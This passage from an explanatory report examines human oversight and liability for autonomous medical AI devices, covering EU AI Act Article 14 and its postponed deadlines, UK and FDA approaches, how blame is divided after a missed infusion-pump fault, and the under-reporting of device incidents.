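Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a stop button alone is not enough. But the article mainly governs design, and it sets no minimum rate at which people must catch faults. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, so an assessor could reasonably ask for simulator results. How often assessors will do so probably depends on technical standards, which are late.

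The Act also applies only to AI, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce an output. Its introduction excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 14 therefore probably does not cover an implanted defibrillator with a fixed rule for counting heartbeats, although the device delivers shocks with nobody involved. It does cover AI that reads medical images, even when a radiologist checks every result.

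### When Article 14 reaches medical devices

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties apply later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date for high-risk medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the preparation of standards was delayed.

Even then, many devices will be exempt. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company that sold its first AI-controlled pump on 1 August 2028 could keep selling identical pumps for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this deadline may apply to devices for some public hospitals.

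The Commission can also limit Article 14 for particular devices where device law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, which may cover Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Article 26 isn't on that list, so the limits could reduce a maker's oversight duties but not the hospital's.

The same regulation softened a more general duty to train staff. Makers and users of AI must now take measures to support "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could comply even if some nurses finished its course unable to recognise a failing pump, although Article 26 will require more once it applies.

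A larger change is still under negotiation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if a further act required it.

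Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposed a similar amendment to the AI Act, argued that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose its duties. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* replies for the industry that device law already requires evidence of clinical validity and monitoring after sale, and that a second assessment would add no meaningful check. This argument is fair on accuracy but weaker on oversight. Device law requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors, and to prevent or signal dangerous errors in the amount of a drug delivered, but it has no equivalent of Article 14.

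MedTech Europe reported that the July 2026 amendments left devices under both sets of rules. In early December the European Parliament's health committee approved changes that largely keep the Commission's proposal to revise device law, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. Makers therefore can't be sure that Article 14 will still apply to them when its date arrives.

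### British policy and the international papers

Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover devices, and in England two NHS clinical safety standards put separate duties on developers and hospitals. Rules from other fields can add more specific duties. Nash and colleagues explained, for example, that radiation rules required a person to sign every X-ray report. The signature shows that somebody took responsibility for the report, but not how carefully they looked.

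The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Of the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence, 73% thought the current framework was insufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Because respondents chose to take part, this figure may not reflect wider opinion.

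The MHRA's final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, appeared on 10 September 2026. According to its foreword, patients, carers and the public consistently stressed human oversight. Its recommendations include continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients, according to Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare*.

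The Commission also recommended staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on a learner driver's car. In principle, this could allow a device more independence as evidence about it builds up. None of this is law yet, and the MHRA says a cross-government response will follow.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) offers a common vocabulary. Its January 2025 paper, N81, covers how to describe medical software, including its intended use, and relate that description to the software's risks. In April 2026 the forum released N93, a draft on the AI life cycle. National regulators may adopt ideas from either paper, but neither can itself oblige a maker or hospital to show that oversight works.

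The table compares the main texts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | What it asks about oversight | Must anyone show that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exclusion | Binding law | The clinician can review the basis for a recommendation | No |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Final, non-binding | Plain-language information and enough time to review it | Only through usability tests in some cases |
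| FDA closed-loop guidance | Final, non-binding | Users can recognise a fault and step in | Yes, it recommends tests with users |
| FDA paper on generative AI | For discussion | Closer scrutiny as autonomy and possible harm increase | Not settled |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, for devices from August 2028 | People can oversee the system effectively | Partly, depending on how assessors test it |
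| EU medical device regulation | Binding now | Makers reduce the risk of use errors | Only as part of showing that risks are acceptable |
| UK National Commission | Recommendations | Monitoring throughout a device's life | Not settled |

The FDA's non-binding guidance on closed-loop devices is the clearest about the evidence manufacturers should provide to show that users can intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will be binding on manufacturers, but it is less specific about the evidence they need.

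### Who answers for one missed fault?

Suppose the norepinephrine pump's pressure sensor slips at three in the morning, as in the earlier example, and the pump gives too little of the drug. An alarm sounds after ten minutes. The nurse, who has four patients although the instructions allow only two, arrives five minutes later. The patient's kidneys are injured.

| Party | What they controlled | Question for an investigation |
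|---|---|---|
| Maker | The sensor check, the alarm and the instructions | Could a reasonable design have detected the false reading sooner? |
| Hospital | Staffing, training and the choice of pump | Why did the nurse have four patients? |
| Nurse | The response to the alarm | Would a competent nurse in the same position have come sooner? |
| Doctor | The decision to use automatic control | Was the pump suitable for this patient? |
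| Patient | Nothing, while sedated | None |

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that someone fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused the injury. Causation can depend on timing. If a pump fault starts to cause harm after ten minutes and the alarm sounds only after that, even a nurse who responded immediately could not have kept the harm from starting. A nurse's delay may have made the injury worse, but the main problem is the slow alarm.

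The answer would change if the alarm sounded sooner, after five minutes. A nurse with two patients could then correct the pressure just in time, after 9 minutes 15 seconds, as in the safety case. A nurse with four patients might take six minutes to arrive instead of two, delaying the correction to 13 minutes 15 seconds, and the hospital's staffing would then be a cause of the injury. If the nurse had silenced the alarm and returned to a routine task, the nurse would be more personally at fault, although the hospital would usually pay as the employer.

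A patient who operates the device also has some responsibility. An iLet wearer can't reasonably answer for a background dose they had no power to change, but they might share responsibility if they were awake and able to respond and ignored a warning to replace a blocked infusion set.

Patients can also sue the maker over a defective product. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, they don't have to prove negligence. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a nurse's mistake, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. The patient's own carelessness can reduce the payment.

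In the United States, a device's class also affects its maker's liability. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's design or warnings. Makers have much less protection when a device reaches the market by showing equivalence to one already sold. If added autonomy means a device needs premarket approval, its maker must provide stronger evidence of safety, but an injured patient may find it harder to sue.

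### The supervisor as a "liability sink"

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology by absorbing the blame, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

Doctors' organisations now make a similar argument about medical AI. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, welcomed the National Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink". Healthcare Management quotes her agreeing with the Commission that professionals should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in this view, but the principle is sound, because a nurse can't manage a risk that causes harm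 before the alarm sounds.

There is less evidence about whom courts blame. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 73% sided with the patient if AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too, so sharing the mistake with AI did not make the radiologist a scapegoat. Because the experiment used written cases and the radiologist had a real chance to examine the scan, it can't show how a jury would treat a nurse who had no time to act.

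Fear of blame can affect care even if few claims succeed. A clinician who expects to answer for every miss but not for needless referrals has good reason to override software that clears patients. This may partly explain why second readers overturned so many of DERM's proposed discharges. Uncertainty about liability also discourages hospitals from buying such products. According to MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*, commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption.

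### Should the maker answer when a device acts alone?

The best argument for holding the maker liable is that the maker can prevent errors no supervisor can catch. In the earlier example of 100 pump faults a year, adding an independent arm cuff reduced serious harms from 7.2 to 1.8. Suppose each harm costs £200,000 in compensation. If the maker has to pay, the cuff saves it about £1.08 million a year, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on adding one. If nurses and hospitals pay, the maker saves nothing directly and may prefer to add another warning to the instructions.

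The maker also has the design records and can spread the cost of compensation across every device it sells. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses and carry suitable insurance. That position is hard to dispute for a product such as IDx-DR, because no clinician looks at the photographs before the patient gets a result.

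The main reply is that clinicians still choose when to use a device. IDx-DR's American authorisation excludes patients with treated retinopathy, but its maker doesn't decide whether a clinic tests them. If makers paid for every injury, hospitals would have less reason to select patients carefully, train staff or maintain equipment. Makers might also restrict the permitted use so tightly that few patients could benefit.

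This reply justifies holding clinicians responsible for the choice, but not for everything the device does afterwards. A doctor who prescribes an implanted defibrillator should answer for choosing an unsuitable patient or the wrong settings. If the device then misreads electrical noise and delivers a needless shock, the doctor has no chance to stop it. The choice may also be limited, since a nurse may have to use whichever pump the hospital bought.

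A reasonable division of responsibility would hold the manufacturer accountable for what the device does within its intended use, the hospital for staffing and training, and clinicians for decisions they had the time and information to make. To apply it, investigators need a record of what the device measured, did and showed the user; without one, the person at the bedside is the easiest to blame.

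### Incidents that nobody reports

Courts and regulators can only act on failures they hear about. In the US, device makers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors and patients don't have to. In the EU, makers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, and less time for deaths and serious threats to public health.

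Many problems never enter this system. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so today's share may be higher. Reports can also be late. Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022 for a 2025 study in *The BMJ*. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, and about 9% took more than six months.

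When few injuries are reported, a fault can go undiscovered for a long time. If each injury has an independent 5% chance of being reported, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 reaches the regulator (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The true chance may be higher for an autonomous device, because people must first suspect that the device caused the injury. If a ventilator masks a patient's failing lungs and the patient dies, the cause can seem to be pneumonia. A cancer that a device misses may be found years later at another hospital.

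Regulators can also learn little from incident reports about how often supervision succeeds. When a nurse notices a false reading and corrects the dose in time, no one is injured, and American hospitals don't have to report the malfunction. A regulator might receive three reports of missed faults without knowing whether nurses caught three others or 3,000. The intervention logs that the FDA recommends for closed-loop devices could provide that count if hospitals also checked whether each intervention was right.
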